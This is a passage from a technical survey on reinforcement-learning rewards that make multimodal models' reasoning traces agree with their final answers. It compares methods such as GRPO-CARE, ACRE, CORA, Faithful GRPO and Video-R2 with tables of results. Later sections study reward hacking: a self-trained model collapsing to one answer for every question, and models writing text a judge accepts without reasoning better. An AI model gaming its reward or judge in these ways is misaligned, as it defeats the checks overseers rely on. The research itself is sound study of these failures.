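| C | wrong | agrees with the answer | 0 | −0.96 | −1 |
| D | wrong | supports another answer | 0 | −0.96 | −1 |

Training still reinforces B, though less than half as strongly as A. B's advantage becomes negative only when most of the group is correct. For example, if half of the correct rollouts get the bonus, it becomes negative once more than 80% of the group is correct. If all four rollouts were correct and two got the bonus, those two would have an advantage of +1 and the others −1, whereas under ordinary GRPO the model would learn nothing from the question. The bonus therefore discourages inconsistency most on questions the model can already answer.

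The method has the least effect on hard questions. If only one rollout in a group is correct, the method compares that rollout only with itself, so the rollout always gets the bonus, even if its trace contradicts its answer. The reference model also receives the video and the options, so it may assign the right answer a high probability without using the trace.

### How much the bonus adds

SEED-Bench-R1, Chen and colleagues' video benchmark, has three levels: kitchens that also appear in the training data, new kitchens, and new activities in new places. The table gives accuracy at each level and consistency between the reasoning trace and the answer, as judged by GPT-4.1, all in percent. The third and fourth rows show results for other consistency rewards that Chen and colleagues tried.

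| Training | Familiar kitchens | New kitchens | New activities | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 52.3 | 53.2 | 46.7 | 57.9 |
| GRPO without the KL penalty | 55.4 | 54.4 | 51.3 | 70.0 |
| Bonus proportional to likelihood | 56.6 | 55.5 | 50.6 | 80.3 |
| Bonus for a correct regenerated answer | 55.2 | 54.2 | 49.4 | 86.4 |
| GRPO-CARE | 57.0 | 57.0 | 53.4 | 82.4 |

GRPO-CARE raised consistency by 24.5 points over GRPO and accuracy on the hardest level by 6.7 points. But removing the KL penalty accounts for about half of the consistency gain and more than two thirds of the accuracy gain. The bonus itself added about 12 points to consistency and 2 points to accuracy, which is about 28 more correct answers on the hardest level's 1,321 questions.

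The proportional bonus gives every correct rollout 0.5 times its likelihood, so A would get 0.45 and B 0.15. Chen and colleagues suggest that this bonus did worse on the hardest level because it relies too much on the reference model's exact probabilities, which are imperfect. GRPO-CARE uses those probabilities only to decide which rollouts pass.

Regenerating the answer is the most direct check of the three. The reference model reads the reasoning trace and writes its own answer, and the rollout gets the bonus if that answer is correct. This can reward a rollout with sound reasoning and a wrong submitted answer, which GRPO-CARE never does. The resulting model had the highest consistency, 86.4%, but not the highest accuracy. It was no more accurate than the model trained with only the KL penalty removed, and 1.9 points less accurate on the hardest level. Chen and colleagues attribute this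 to the randomness of sampling a new answer.

A consistent trace can also contain little reasoning. On the golf question from the previous section, the model trained with GRPO-CARE correctly chose to hit the ball. Its trace goes through the options, notes that the ball is on the tee and ends with "The answer is straightforward", without choosing any of them. The trace fits the answer, but a judge that required the trace to choose an option would call the response inconsistent.

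The accuracy gains also appeared with other starting models. On the hardest level, GRPO-CARE scored 53.8% to GRPO's 44.9% with Qwen2-VL-7B, and 43.5% to 35.4% with Qwen2.5-VL-3B. After the same video training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 81.6% on GSM8K's text-only arithmetic problems with GRPO-CARE and 74.1% with GRPO. These comparisons don't separate the effect of the bonus from that of removing the KL penalty, and they don't include consistency scores.

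The gains were much smaller in an outside test, though on a very different model. Son, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization*, reimplemented GRPO-CARE for a text-only maths model with 1.5 billion parameters. Average accuracy was 50.1%, compared with 49.5% for GRPO. That difference means little, because GRPO's average had a standard deviation of 1.9 points across three training runs.

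They also had people read traces for 100 problems that all the compared models had answered correctly. The readers, who didn't know which model wrote each trace, found unresolved errors or insufficient support in 27% of GRPO-CARE's traces and 32% of GRPO's. A difference of five traces in a hundred is weak evidence of an improvement, and a small text-only model may have had less to remove of the inconsistency seen in multimodal models.

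### ACRE's second answer after a shuffle

ACRE turns the option-shuffling test into a training reward. Huang and colleagues base the reward on the model's original answer and the answer it gives from the same trace after the options are shuffled. The table shows their best-performing reward values and the total reward, assuming a correct original answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The table omits the rewards for format and length.

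| First answer | Second answer | Consistency reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | 1 | 2 |
| correct | wrong | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| wrong | correct | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| wrong | same wrong answer | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| wrong | different wrong answer | 0 | 0 |

With these values, a correct answer that changes after the shuffle loses only 0.1 out of 2, although Huang and colleagues describe ACRE as giving a high reward only when both answers are correct and agree. Suppose that in the group of four, the second answer always follows the trace, and D's trace supports the correct answer. The rewards for A, B, C and D are then 2, 1.9, 0.3 and 0.9, and the advantages are about +1.02, +0.88, −1.38 and −0.53. B does almost as well as A, but the consistency reward has a larger effect on wrong answers, where training discourages D's sound reasoning much less than C's faulty reasoning.

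ACRE improved ordinary trace-answer consistency. On MathVista, the share of its responses judged consistent (CACR) was 87.5%, 6.2 points above GRPO and 2.3 above the model before reinforcement learning. On MMVU, ACRE's share was 3.1 points above GRPO's but only half a point above that of the model before reinforcement learning. Human experts also judged more of ACRE's responses consistent than GRPO's, but the difference was only four of 50 responses on MathVista and two of 50 on MMVU.

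On MMVU, the share of answers that stayed the same after a shuffle was about 25 points higher with ACRE than with GRPO. That isn't surprising, since ACRE trains on the same operation that the test uses. The gains of only 4 points on Video-MME and 7 on TempCompass are more surprising. On these two benchmarks, the model still changed its answer after most shuffles, even though training had rewarded it for keeping the same one.

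ACRE's average accuracy on three video benchmarks was 63.7%, 2.2 points above GRPO's. Most of the gain came from MMVU, where accuracy rose from 60.8% to 65.6%, while Video-MME gained only 0.3 points. Huang and colleagues also used MMVU to compare reward values, so the 65.6% is the best of several results. The worst was 62.9%, still above GRPO's 60.8%.

The method adds fairly little compute because the second pass generates only an answer. In one comparison, it raised training time from 4.5 to 5.6 GPU hours. In this form, it works only for multiple-choice questions.

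### Self-Consistency Sampling

Self-Consistency Sampling cuts a model's reasoning trace short and has the model finish it several times. If every completion reaches the same answer, the reward treats the reasoning as reliable. *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling* (NeurIPS 2025) proposes this method for multiple-choice questions, where guessing is easy. In the paper, training a model on geometry problems raised accuracy by 5.6 points with multiple-choice questions and by 12.0 points with open-ended ones.

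In the version with the largest gain, the method keeps the first 80% of the trace and generates four new endings. It also adds a different amount of random noise to the image each time. If the question has $N$ options and the new endings give $|\mathcal{A}|$ different answers, the consistency reward is

$$r_{\text{con}} = c\,\frac{N - |\mathcal{A}|}{N},$$

where $c$ sets its weight. With four options, four matching answers earn $0.75c$ and four different ones earn nothing.

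The published algorithm computes this reward from the new answers only, without comparing the trace with the submitted answer. If a trace leads to C all four times but the submitted answer was B, the response still earns the full consistency reward, and it earns the full accuracy reward too if B is correct. A wrong answer can also earn the full consistency reward if the model reaches it every time.

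The method assumes that faulty reasoning leads to scattered answers and sound reasoning to a stable one. The researchers tested the second assumption by regenerating the final answer four times for each of 100 correctly reasoned responses per benchmark, and found an average of 1.0 to 1.1 different answers per response. For faulty reasoning, their derivation assumes that the model chooses among the options at random. This fits cases where the model guesses, but not cases where it misreads a diagram the same way each time.

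Most of the results are accuracies averaged over six image benchmarks. The table gives these averages in percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained with four reinforcement learning algorithms. One of them, RLOO, compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the other rollouts.

| Algorithm | Without Self-Consistency Sampling | With it |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 57.8 | 65.5 |
| REINFORCE++ | 60.9 | 62.9 |
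| REINFORCE++-baseline | 61.3 | 63.0 |
| GRPO | 63.6 | 64.5 |

The 7.7-point gain in the paper's abstract was with RLOO, which was the weakest algorithm without the method. GRPO gained 0.9 points, but with the settings that worked best for RLOO, it scored 63.2%, slightly worse than without the method. Generating the extra endings raised RLOO's training time by 38%.

The researchers also measured the quality of the reasoning, though not trace-answer inconsistency specifically. For each of the six benchmarks, people compared 100 responses with correct answers against published solutions and counted those with unfaithful reasoning. The average count per benchmark fell from 25.0 before training with Self-Consistency Sampling to 21.2 after it, a drop of 23 responses out of 600 that could be partly due to chance.

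This comparison doesn't include a model trained by reinforcement learning without the method, so we can't tell what the consistency reward contributed. The drop in the count is still mildly encouraging, because outcome-only training usually makes traces less consistent with their answers.

### TACO's overlapping boxes

In tasks where the model has to locate an object, a simple calculation can replace the second run. Kan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *TACO*, have the model give the object's position as a box twice, once in the trace and once as the final answer. The reward is the area common to the trace's box, the answer's box and the correct box, divided by the total area that the three cover:

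$$r = \frac{|B_{\text{trace}} \cap B_{\text{answer}} \cap B_{\text{correct}}|}{|B_{\text{trace}} \cup B_{\text{answer}} \cup B_{\text{correct}}|}.$$

If the answer's box is exactly right but the trace's box is the same size and only half overlaps it, the reward is 1/3. If the two boxes don't overlap at all, the reward is zero, even though the answer is perfect. Applied to the group of four, this rule would give B the same reward as the two wrong rollouts, so training would discourage B. The rule is much stricter than GRPO-CARE's or ACRE's, and two matching boxes in the wrong place get no reward. A model could still satisfy it by writing the same box twice after reasoning that has little to do with either.

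Ordinary questions about images have no boxes to compare, so for these questions in TACO, Kan and colleagues use a larger outside model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, to score the trace.

Kan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B and tested it on LISA, a set of object-location questions that need some reasoning. Their full method scored 75.1%, against 61.2% for VLM-R1, a GRPO-based method. The consistency reward accounts for 2.0 points of that gain, and resizing the images at test time accounts for 8.6. On three better-known benchmarks, the consistency reward added between 0.6 and 1.0 points. They report accuracy but no inconsistency rate, so their results don't show how much more often the trace and answer agreed.

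The reward also made the model write longer traces, and training then became unstable. Responses suddenly shortened, and the model produced repetitive answers and garbled code. Kan and colleagues attribute the instability to a few difficult examples that push the model far from its reference copy. They skip the update for these examples and return to them later, which added another 1.9 points on LISA.

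### When a model confirms its own errors

A reward computed from a model's own answers can reward its mistakes. The risk is clearest in methods that use no answer key and reward each rollout for matching the group's most common answer. Suppose a chart shows a bar of 40, and five of eight rollouts read it as 50 while three read it correctly. The five wrong rollouts get an advantage of about +0.77 and the three correct ones about −1.29, so training makes the wrong reading more likely.

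In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a text-only maths model this way. At first it improved about as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. On the largest training set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed while the reward kept rising. By the end, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Giving one answer to everything is an optimal strategy under this reward, because the rollouts then always agree.

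Encouraging the model to try more varied answers doesn't solve the problem. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that exploration which treats all answers alike preserves the order of their probabilities. It can keep the correct answer among those the model gives, but it can't make that answer overtake a more common wrong one. Supplying some correct answers from outside seems to help. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model that graded its own solutions also collapsed, and giving the grader correct answers for as few as 1% of the questions prevented this. *When Models Judge Themselves* (2026), which trains multimodal models without an answer key, instead adds a judge's score as a limited correction.

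GRPO-CARE, ACRE, Self-Consistency Sampling and TACO all use an answer key, so a collapse this complete is unlikely. But ACRE and Self-Consistency Sampling can reinforce wrong answers when no rollout in a group is correct. Suppose all eight rollouts under ACRE are wrong, and four repeat their wrong answer after the shuffle while four switch to a different one. The first four get a reward of 0.3 and the rest get 0. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are +1 and −1, as large as if four of the eight answers had been correct. With outcome-only rewards, all eight rollouts would get the same reward and their advantages would be zero.

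GRPO-CARE avoids this by giving the bonus only to correct answers. The evidence on whether this restriction matters is mixed. Huang and colleagues found that ACRE's accuracy on MMVU was 64.3% with no reward for repeating a wrong answer, 65.6% with a reward of 0.3, and 62.9% with a reward of 0.5. Son and colleagues tested the restriction with their own method, which rewards a trace for resembling the other traces in its group. Accuracy was 55.5% when only correct rollouts could earn the reward and 51.9% when all rollouts could. Each figure comes from one training run.

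Chen and colleagues' second safeguard is the slowly updated reference. They argue that the current model is prone to "self-confirmation bias", while a frozen copy of the original can't follow the more sophisticated reasoning the model learns. The table gives accuracy in percent for all three references. The last row, from their other experiments, has neither a bonus nor a KL penalty.

| Model that scores the answers | Familiar kitchens | New kitchens | New activities |
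|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy | 51.6 | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| Slowly updated copy | 57.0 | 57.0 | 53.4 |
| Current model | 52.7 | 53.5 | 51.2 |
| No bonus | 55.4 | 54.4 | 51.3 |

The slowly updated copy clearly worked best. With either of the others, adding the bonus lowered scores by up to four points. This supports the design, but it doesn't show that self-confirmation was the problem with using the current model, because Chen and colleagues don't report consistency rates for these versions.

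The third safeguard, the cap, stops the model from gaining by making an already likely answer even more likely. If two correct answers have likelihoods of 0.96 and 0.99, both count as 0.95 and both get the bonus. Without the cap, the 0.96 answer would miss it. In familiar kitchens, accuracy was 57.0% with the cap at 0.95 and 54.0% with no cap, again below the 55.4% without any bonus.

Some of these differences may come from variation between training runs. When Chen and colleagues widened the margin in step 5 from 0.01 to 0.1, accuracy in familiar kitchens fell to 50.5%. A wider margin lets more correct rollouts pass, and if all of them pass, the bonus has almost no effect on the advantages. Accuracy should therefore have moved closer to the 55.4% measured without a bonus, but it was about five points below that. Chen and colleagues report one score per setting, so it isn't clear how much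 a repeat run would differ.

Even with all three safeguards, the reference is likely to misread an image in the same way as the model, because it starts from the same weights and then learns from the model. Limiting the bonus to correct answers keeps wrong answers from earning it, but bad reasoning that ends in the right answer can still be rewarded. If a trace misdescribes the video and then names the correct option, the reference will probably assign that option a high probability, and the rollout can earn the full bonus.

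## Rewards from an outside judge of consistency

Training can use a separate judge to assess consistency instead of computing it from the model's own answers. The judge checks whether the trace in each rollout supports the submitted answer, and the result becomes part of the reward.

The simplest version gives 1 point for a correct answer and 1 point for consistency. The table applies it to the earlier group of four rollouts. The last two columns show the results if only correct answers can earn the consistency point.

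| Rollout | Final answer | Trace | Total | Advantage | Total, correct answers only | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | agrees with the answer | 2 | +1.41 | 2 | +1.51 |
| B | correct | supports another answer | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.30 |
| C | wrong | agrees with the answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.90 |
| D | wrong | supports another answer | 0 | −1.41 | 0 | −0.90 |

With the simple sum, C's consistent but wrong answer scores the same as B's correct one, and training no longer discourages C. On a hard question, the model can then earn points more easily by agreeing with its own guess than by finding the right answer.

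Kancheti and colleagues reward consistency only for correct answers, a practice often called masking, because a model could otherwise raise its score with answers that are wrong but coherent.

Another remedy is to normalise each reward separately and then add the resulting advantages. Suppose all four rollouts in a group are correct, and a judge scores their consistency at 0.95, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. If GRPO adds the rewards before normalising, it divides the differences in consistency by their standard deviation, giving advantages of +1 and −1. Right and wrong answers get these same advantages when a group is evenly split between them. With separate normalisation, the accuracy advantage is zero and the consistency advantage is ±1 times a chosen weight, so a weight of 0.05 reduces it to ±0.05.

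*GDPO* (2026) points out that adding the rewards before normalising them also loses information. In a group of two where one rollout earns neither reward, the other gets an advantage of +1 whether it earns one reward or both. Normalising each reward separately and then adding gives it +1 for one reward and +2 for both, before a final rescaling across the batch.

Separate normalisation breaks the tie between B and C only if the two rewards have different weights. With equal weights, both still get 0. If consistency has half the weight of the other reward, B gets +0.5 and C gets −0.5. A consistency score that is the same for every rollout in a group becomes zero under either method, although Kancheti and colleagues argue that separate normalisation preserves its signal.

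### CORA's small classifier

CORA, the method that Cao and colleagues propose, replaces the large judge model with ModernBERT, a small language model that classifies text instead of writing it. They took about 90,000 of the responses that GPT-5 had judged and trained the classifier on 80% of them. The classifier receives the question, the trace, and a statement of the form "The final answer is" plus the submitted answer, but not the image. It outputs the probability that the statement follows from the trace.

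That probability is the consistency reward, $r_{\text{cons}}$. The task reward, $r_{\text{task}}$, covers accuracy and format. For rollout $i$, the advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i = \alpha\,\frac{r_{\text{task},i} - \mu_{\text{task}}}{\sigma_{\text{task}}} + \beta\,\frac{r_{\text{cons},i} - \mu_{\text{cons}}}{\sigma_{\text{cons}}},$$

where each mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ comes from the rollouts for the same question. CORA doesn't mask, so wrong answers can earn the consistency reward too. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5 for maths and puzzles but only 0.05 for spatial questions.

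The table compares inconsistency rates after outcome-only GRPO and after CORA, in percent.

| Model | CVBench | MathVista | MathVision | PuzzleVQA | AlgoPuzzleVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.1 → 7.4 | 9.9 → 6.5 | 15.8 → 8.3 | 16.3 → 3.4 | 12.5 → 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 10.4 → 9.1 | 10.1 → 15.1 | 25.5 → 25.0 | 32.7 → 24.1 | 31.5 → 30.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.6 → 8.6 | 16.1 → 15.3 | 10.8 → 9.7 | 30.2 → 5.0 | 16.5 → 5.3 |
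| Qwen2-VL-2B | 17.8 → 12.4 | 74.9 → 55.5 | 47.0 → 54.8 | 100 → 99.9 | 96.6 → 99.1 |

The inconsistency rate fell in 17 of the 20 cases, but many of the changes are small. The two 7-billion-parameter models improved most clearly on puzzles. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate fell from 16.29% to 3.37% on PuzzleVQA. CORA made Qwen2-VL-2B more inconsistent on MathVision (46.96% to 54.78%) and Qwen2.5-VL-3B more inconsistent on MathVista (10.05% to 15.08%).

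Cao and colleagues suggest that small models often write traces too empty for a consistency reward to improve. Normalising the consistency reward separately could make this worse. If every trace in a group is empty and the classifier's scores range from 0.01 to 0.03, dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages from this noise as large as those from a real difference.

The gains also differ between benchmarks. Inconsistency fell sharply on the puzzles in PuzzleVQA but barely changed on the spatial questions in CVBench. Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to how much reasoning each task needs, but the training settings may matter as much. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on spatial questions, they switch the consistency reward on at step 200 with a weight of 0.3, halve the weight every 40 steps, and drop the reward once the weight is below 0.05. The reward is active for about 100 steps,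 with a $\beta$ of 0.05. For puzzles, it stays on from step 400 until the end of training, with a $\beta$ of 0.5.

The gradual decay probably has very little effect until the reward switches off. The weight multiplies every consistency score in a group and their standard deviation equally, so it cancels out of the formula above.

Accuracy rose in 15 of the 20 cases, mostly by less than two points. These gains did not reliably come with lower inconsistency, although Cao and colleagues associate the two. Qwen2-VL-2B had the largest gain, from 51.1% to 63.4% on PuzzleVQA, but 99.9% of its responses remained inconsistent. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gained almost two points on MathVista while becoming less consistent.

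On PuzzleVQA, CORA mostly changed the reasoning traces for answers that were already right. The share of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's responses that were correct and consistent rose from 62.6% to 73.6%, while overall accuracy rose by less than a point. On MathVision, most of the newly consistent responses were wrong. The share of consistent but wrong responses rose by 23.6 points, compared with 6.4 points for consistent and correct ones.

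Cao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the same rewards added together before normalisation. This version had much lower inconsistency on CVBench (1.2%), MathVista (0.5%) and PuzzleVQA (0.6%), but was one to three points less accurate than CORA on every benchmark. They explain that late in training, the rollouts in a group are usually either all right or all wrong, so differences in consistency dominate the summed reward. The summed version also has no equivalent of the small $\beta$ for spatial questions, so the two versions differ in how much consistency counts.

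### Faithful GRPO's rising weights

A fixed weight for consistency may be too low early in training and too high later. Kancheti and colleagues' method, Faithful GRPO, instead sets a target and changes the weight according to how far the model is from it. It has targets for three scores:

- Consistency: a judge model reads the trace and the answer, without the image, and decides whether they agree. The target is 95% of correct responses.
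- Accurate statements: a judge that sees the image checks each sentence of the trace that makes a claim about it. The target is again 95%, averaged over correct responses.
- Accurate boxes: a formula compares the boxes that the trace draws around objects with the annotated ones, where annotations exist. The target is an average score of 0.7.

After each batch, the method updates the weight $\lambda_k$ of each score:

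$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \min\big(5,\ \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + 0.05\,(\tau_k - \bar{c}_k)\big)\big),$$

where $\tau_k$ is the target and $\bar{c}_k$ the batch average. Each weight starts at 1. If only 75% of correct responses are consistent, the consistency weight rises by 0.01 per update, and if all of them are, it falls by 0.0025. The method normalises each score separately and combines the advantages:

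$$\hat{A}_i = \hat{A}_{\text{task},i} + \sum_k \lambda_k\,\hat{A}_{k,i}.$$

Kancheti and colleagues call the targets constraints, but the model is not guaranteed to meet them. On the test benchmarks, 86.0% of the finished model's statements about the images were accurate, compared with 72.7% after ordinary GRPO and a training target of 95%.

On the seven spatial benchmarks, Faithful GRPO lowered the inconsistency rate from 26.1% (24.5% in the paper's abstract) to 1.7% and raised average accuracy from 65.2% to 67.2%. The table compares it with other ways of using the judges' scores. Values are percentages.

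| Training | Accuracy | Inconsistency rate |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, accuracy and format only | 65.2 | 26.1 |
| Consistency and box scores added to the reward | 65.0 | 4.2 |
| Accuracy multiplied by consistency, format by box score | 63.5 | 19.6 |
| Consistency only, normalised separately | 66.2 | 0.5 |
| All three scores, fixed weights | 66.3 | 1.1 |
| Faithful GRPO | 67.2 | 1.7 |

Adding the judge's scores to the reward already removes most of the inconsistency. This lowers accuracy by only 0.2 points, though Kancheti and colleagues describe it as sacrificing accuracy. The combined reward masks consistency, so a correct answer with a conflicting trace still gets a higher reward than a wrong answer.

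In the multiplied version, a correct answer gets no accuracy reward unless the trace supports it. This should discourage inconsistency the most, yet 19.6% of responses were still inconsistent. One possible reason is that the reward provides no signal about consistency when no correct rollout in a group has a supporting trace.

Using the consistency score alone gave the lowest inconsistency rate, 0.54%. The two scores for visual accuracy therefore aren't needed to make traces match answers, though they may have helped accuracy.

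The evidence that rising weights work better than fixed ones is weak. Accuracy was 0.8 points higher with rising weights, but inconsistency was also slightly higher. With benchmarks as small as SAT-Real, which has 150 questions, the standard error of the seven-benchmark average is also about 0.8 points.

More than half of Faithful GRPO's accuracy gain came from MindCube, where accuracy rose from 41.7% to 49.3%, and most of the rest came from OmniSpatial. The GRPO model was least consistent on these two benchmarks. Accuracy fell slightly on two other benchmarks. With the 3-billion-parameter model, average accuracy rose by about one point.

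The model's learned consistency also extended to wrong answers, even though these could never earn the consistency reward. About a third of the final model's answers were wrong, and only 1.7% of all its answers contradicted their reasoning traces, so at most about 5% of the wrong answers can have done so.

### Video-R2's timestamp reward

Maaz and colleagues use consistency as a condition for earning another reward. They trained Video-R2 from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, first with supervised fine-tuning on 10,467 video questions and then with GRPO on 4,804 harder ones. The GRPO stage adds a reward for accurate timestamps to the usual rewards for accuracy and format:

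1. A language model extracts each timestamp from the trace, with a short description of what happens then.
2. A program looks for a matching event in a reference trace by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The times must be within two seconds of each other, and the descriptions must be similar enough in meaning.
3. The reward is the share of the trace's timestamps that have a match.
4. A judge checks whether the trace supports the submitted answer. If it doesn't, the timestamp reward is zero.

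If half of the timestamps match in each of the four rollouts, A earns 1.5, B earns 1, C earns 0.5 and D earns 0, excluding the format reward. Consistency therefore raises the reward for a wrong answer here too, but not to the level of a correct one. A trace without timestamps loses no reward when it contradicts its answer.

The table compares Video-R2 with Video-R1, the earlier model from Feng and colleagues, with the same frame sampling for both. Consistency is the percentage of correct answers that agree with their reasoning trace.

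| Benchmark | Video-R1 consistency | Video-R2 consistency | Video-R1 accuracy | Video-R2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVBench | 77.2 | 82.4 | 65.1 | 67.5 |
| Video-MME | 82.2 | 86.6 | 64.3 | 63.8 |
| TempCompass | 86.0 | 88.3 | 73.5 | 74.9 |
| MLVU | 77.8 | 86.1 | 67.7 | 68.3 |
| LongVideoBench | 75.6 | 85.1 | 57.6 | 59.2 |
| VideoMathQA | 64.7 | 63.7 | 23.6 | 28.8 |
| Video-MMMU | 79.5 | 84.6 | 47.0 | 50.8 |
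| MMVU | 85.0 | 90.2 | 64.0 | 67.4 |
| VSI-Bench | 51.7 | 78.4 | 37.8 | 39.4 |
| MINERVA | 67.4 | 75.1 | 33.9 | 34.9 |
| SciVideoBench | 62.7 | 77.3 | 26.8 | 28.4 |

Video-R2 is more consistent on every benchmark except VideoMathQA, where more than a third of its correct answers still conflict with their traces. But the two models were trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. Maaz and colleagues' own ablation, which reports averages over all eleven benchmarks, isolates it better.

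| Training | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None, prompted to reason first | 47.3 | 55.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 48.9 | 96.8 |
| Then GRPO | 52.3 | 76.8 |
| GRPO with the timestamp reward, no consistency condition | 52.7 | 77.5 |
| GRPO with the timestamp reward and the condition (Video-R2) | 53.0 | 81.6 |
| GRPO with separate timestamp and consistency rewards | 49.3 | 98.4 |

GRPO lowered consistency by 20 points, and Video-R2's reward recovered about 5 of them. Nearly all of that recovery came from the consistency condition. When Maaz and colleagues rewarded consistency directly, it rose to 98.4%, but most of GRPO's accuracy gain disappeared. They call this an open trade-off between interpretability and performance, and suggest that much more training data might reduce it.

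Kancheti and colleagues conclude the opposite, that faithful reasoning and accurate answers are complementary. The studies may disagree because they combined their rewards differently. The table shows the change in average accuracy, in points, compared with outcome-only GRPO in the same study.

| Method | Wrong answers can earn the consistency reward | Normalisation | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
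| Video-R2's direct consistency reward | yes | together | −3.0 |
| CORA's summed version | yes | together | −0.3 |
| Faithful GRPO's added version | no | together | −0.2 |
| CORA | yes | separate | +1.4 |
| Faithful GRPO, consistency only | no | separate | +1.0 |

Only the two methods with separate normalisation gained accuracy. Masking seems to matter less, since CORA doesn't use it. This evidence is only suggestive, because the studies differ in data and tasks, most of the differences are small, and none of the studies tested masking on its own. Still, a trade-off between consistency and accuracy doesn't seem inevitable.

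### AutoRubric's criteria for each problem

A trace can agree with its answer and still contain bad reasoning. AutoRubric, by Jia and colleagues, rewards traces for including the steps that a correct solution needs. It gets these steps from the model's own successful attempts:

1. A version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with one round of outcome-only training writes eight solutions to each problem.
2. If more than three reach the right answer, a larger text-only model compares them and turns the steps they share into a list of criteria.
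3. During training, a smaller judge model, gpt-oss-20b, checks which criteria each rollout meets.

If $r_{\text{ans}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and a rollout meets $k$ of $m$ criteria, its reward is

$$r = \lambda\, r_{\text{ans}} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{k}{m}.$$

The method assumes that a step found in most correct solutions is probably necessary, while a mistake or unnecessary step will appear in only a few. This assumption fails if the model makes the same mistake every time, though the instructions for writing the criteria also call for checking the calculations. Two graduate students rated 100 of the lists of criteria, and the average score was 4.18 out of 5.

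The lists cover 67% of the 38,870 training problems and have about 3.5 criteria each. The remaining problems are mostly the hardest ones, which the model solved in at most three of eight attempts. For problems without a list, training still rewards only the answer.

This reward scores the four rollouts differently than a consistency reward does. If D's trace contains all the right steps but D then submits a wrong answer, it still gets full marks for the criteria. C gets few marks because its reasoning is faulty, even though its answer agrees with that reasoning. The method therefore rewards sound reasoning and encourages consistency only indirectly.

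Consistency improved anyway. The table gives averages over five benchmarks, in percent of all responses.

| Training | Accuracy | Correct but inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 3.8 |
| Outcome-only GRPO | 53.8 | 6.7 |
| GRPO with a judge but no criteria | 53.1 | 3.7 |
| AutoRubric | 55.3 | 2.0 |

A judge with only general instructions removed most of the inconsistency that GRPO had added, but accuracy fell slightly. The specific criteria improved both consistency and accuracy. Late in training, the overall inconsistency rate on MathVision samples was about 10% with AutoRubric and above 20% with outcome-only GRPO.

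*iVGR* (2026) uses a similar idea with a single reference trace instead of a list. When the model produces a trace with a correct answer and accurate boxes, the method saves it as the reference. A 72-billion-parameter language model checks whether later traces written without boxes describe the same visual content. The reward for a question is zero until the method has saved a reference for it. Judges can also rank a group's correct rollouts against each other, as in *Prioritizing the Best* by Jia and colleagues.

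### Whether models learn to satisfy the judge

A model can also earn these rewards by writing text that the judge accepts, without reasoning any better. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this in controlled experiments and warns that automated rewards, including those from judge models, can rise while visual reasoning gets worse.

Maaz and colleagues' direct consistency reward looks like a case of this. It made traces match answers almost perfectly and also raised a second score, a judge's rating of how much a trace appears to rely on the video. That score rose from 69.4 for Video-R2 to 74.5, even though accuracy was 3.7 points lower. The judge isn't given the video, so a trace can score well by mentioning colours, positions and times, even if they are wrong.

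In a CVBench example from Cao and colleagues, a trace becomes consistent with the answer without becoming sound. The question is whether a traffic cone or a trailer is closer to the camera, and the correct answer is the cone. The GRPO model writes in its trace that the cone looks smaller and concludes that the trailer is closer, but then answers "traffic cone". After CORA, the model still writes that the cone looks smaller, but it then gives the cone's size and position as signs that the cone is closer. Only the position supports this, but the trace now agrees with the answer, which is all the classifier checks.

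Some of the Faithful GRPO traces that Kancheti and colleagues publish reach their conclusion almost at once and then repeat it. One about giraffes repeats the count of three in every sentence after the first. The repetition makes a contradiction unlikely but adds no reasoning. It may come from the supervised examples, which had the model zoom in on smaller and smaller regions, rather than from the judge's reward.

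Kancheti and colleagues used different judge models for training and evaluation, so their drop to 1.7% is unlikely to come from a quirk of one judge. The two judges could still share a weakness, such as leniency towards traces that repeat their conclusion.

In the other results, the evaluation is less independent of the training judge. Maaz and colleagues used the same judge for training and evaluation, although with different instructions. Cao and colleagues trained their classifier on GPT-5's verdicts, then used GPT-5 to evaluate the finished models. If GPT-5 tends to misjudge certain traces as consistent, training would favour those traces and the evaluation would miss the problem. This risk is smaller for AutoRubric, because its training judge checks solution steps while the evaluation checks whether the trace's conclusion matches the answer.

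A stronger judge doesn't necessarily give a better reward. When Cao and colleagues replaced their classifier with GPT-4o-mini for training on spatial questions, inconsistency on CVBench fell to 6.0%, from 7.4% for CORA. But accuracy was 75.3%, lower than CORA (78.2%) and plain GRPO (77.8%), and more responses were consistent but wrong (22.1%, compared with 19.0% for CORA). Cao and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini relied on its own knowledge when judging. The comparison covers only one model and one task.

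### What judging costs

Jia and colleagues report that AutoRubric's judge makes each training step take about 40% longer, close to the 38% that Self-Consistency Sampling added by generating extra endings. They limit the added time by checking all the criteria for a rollout in one call, and running more copies of the judge on extra hardware would reduce it further.

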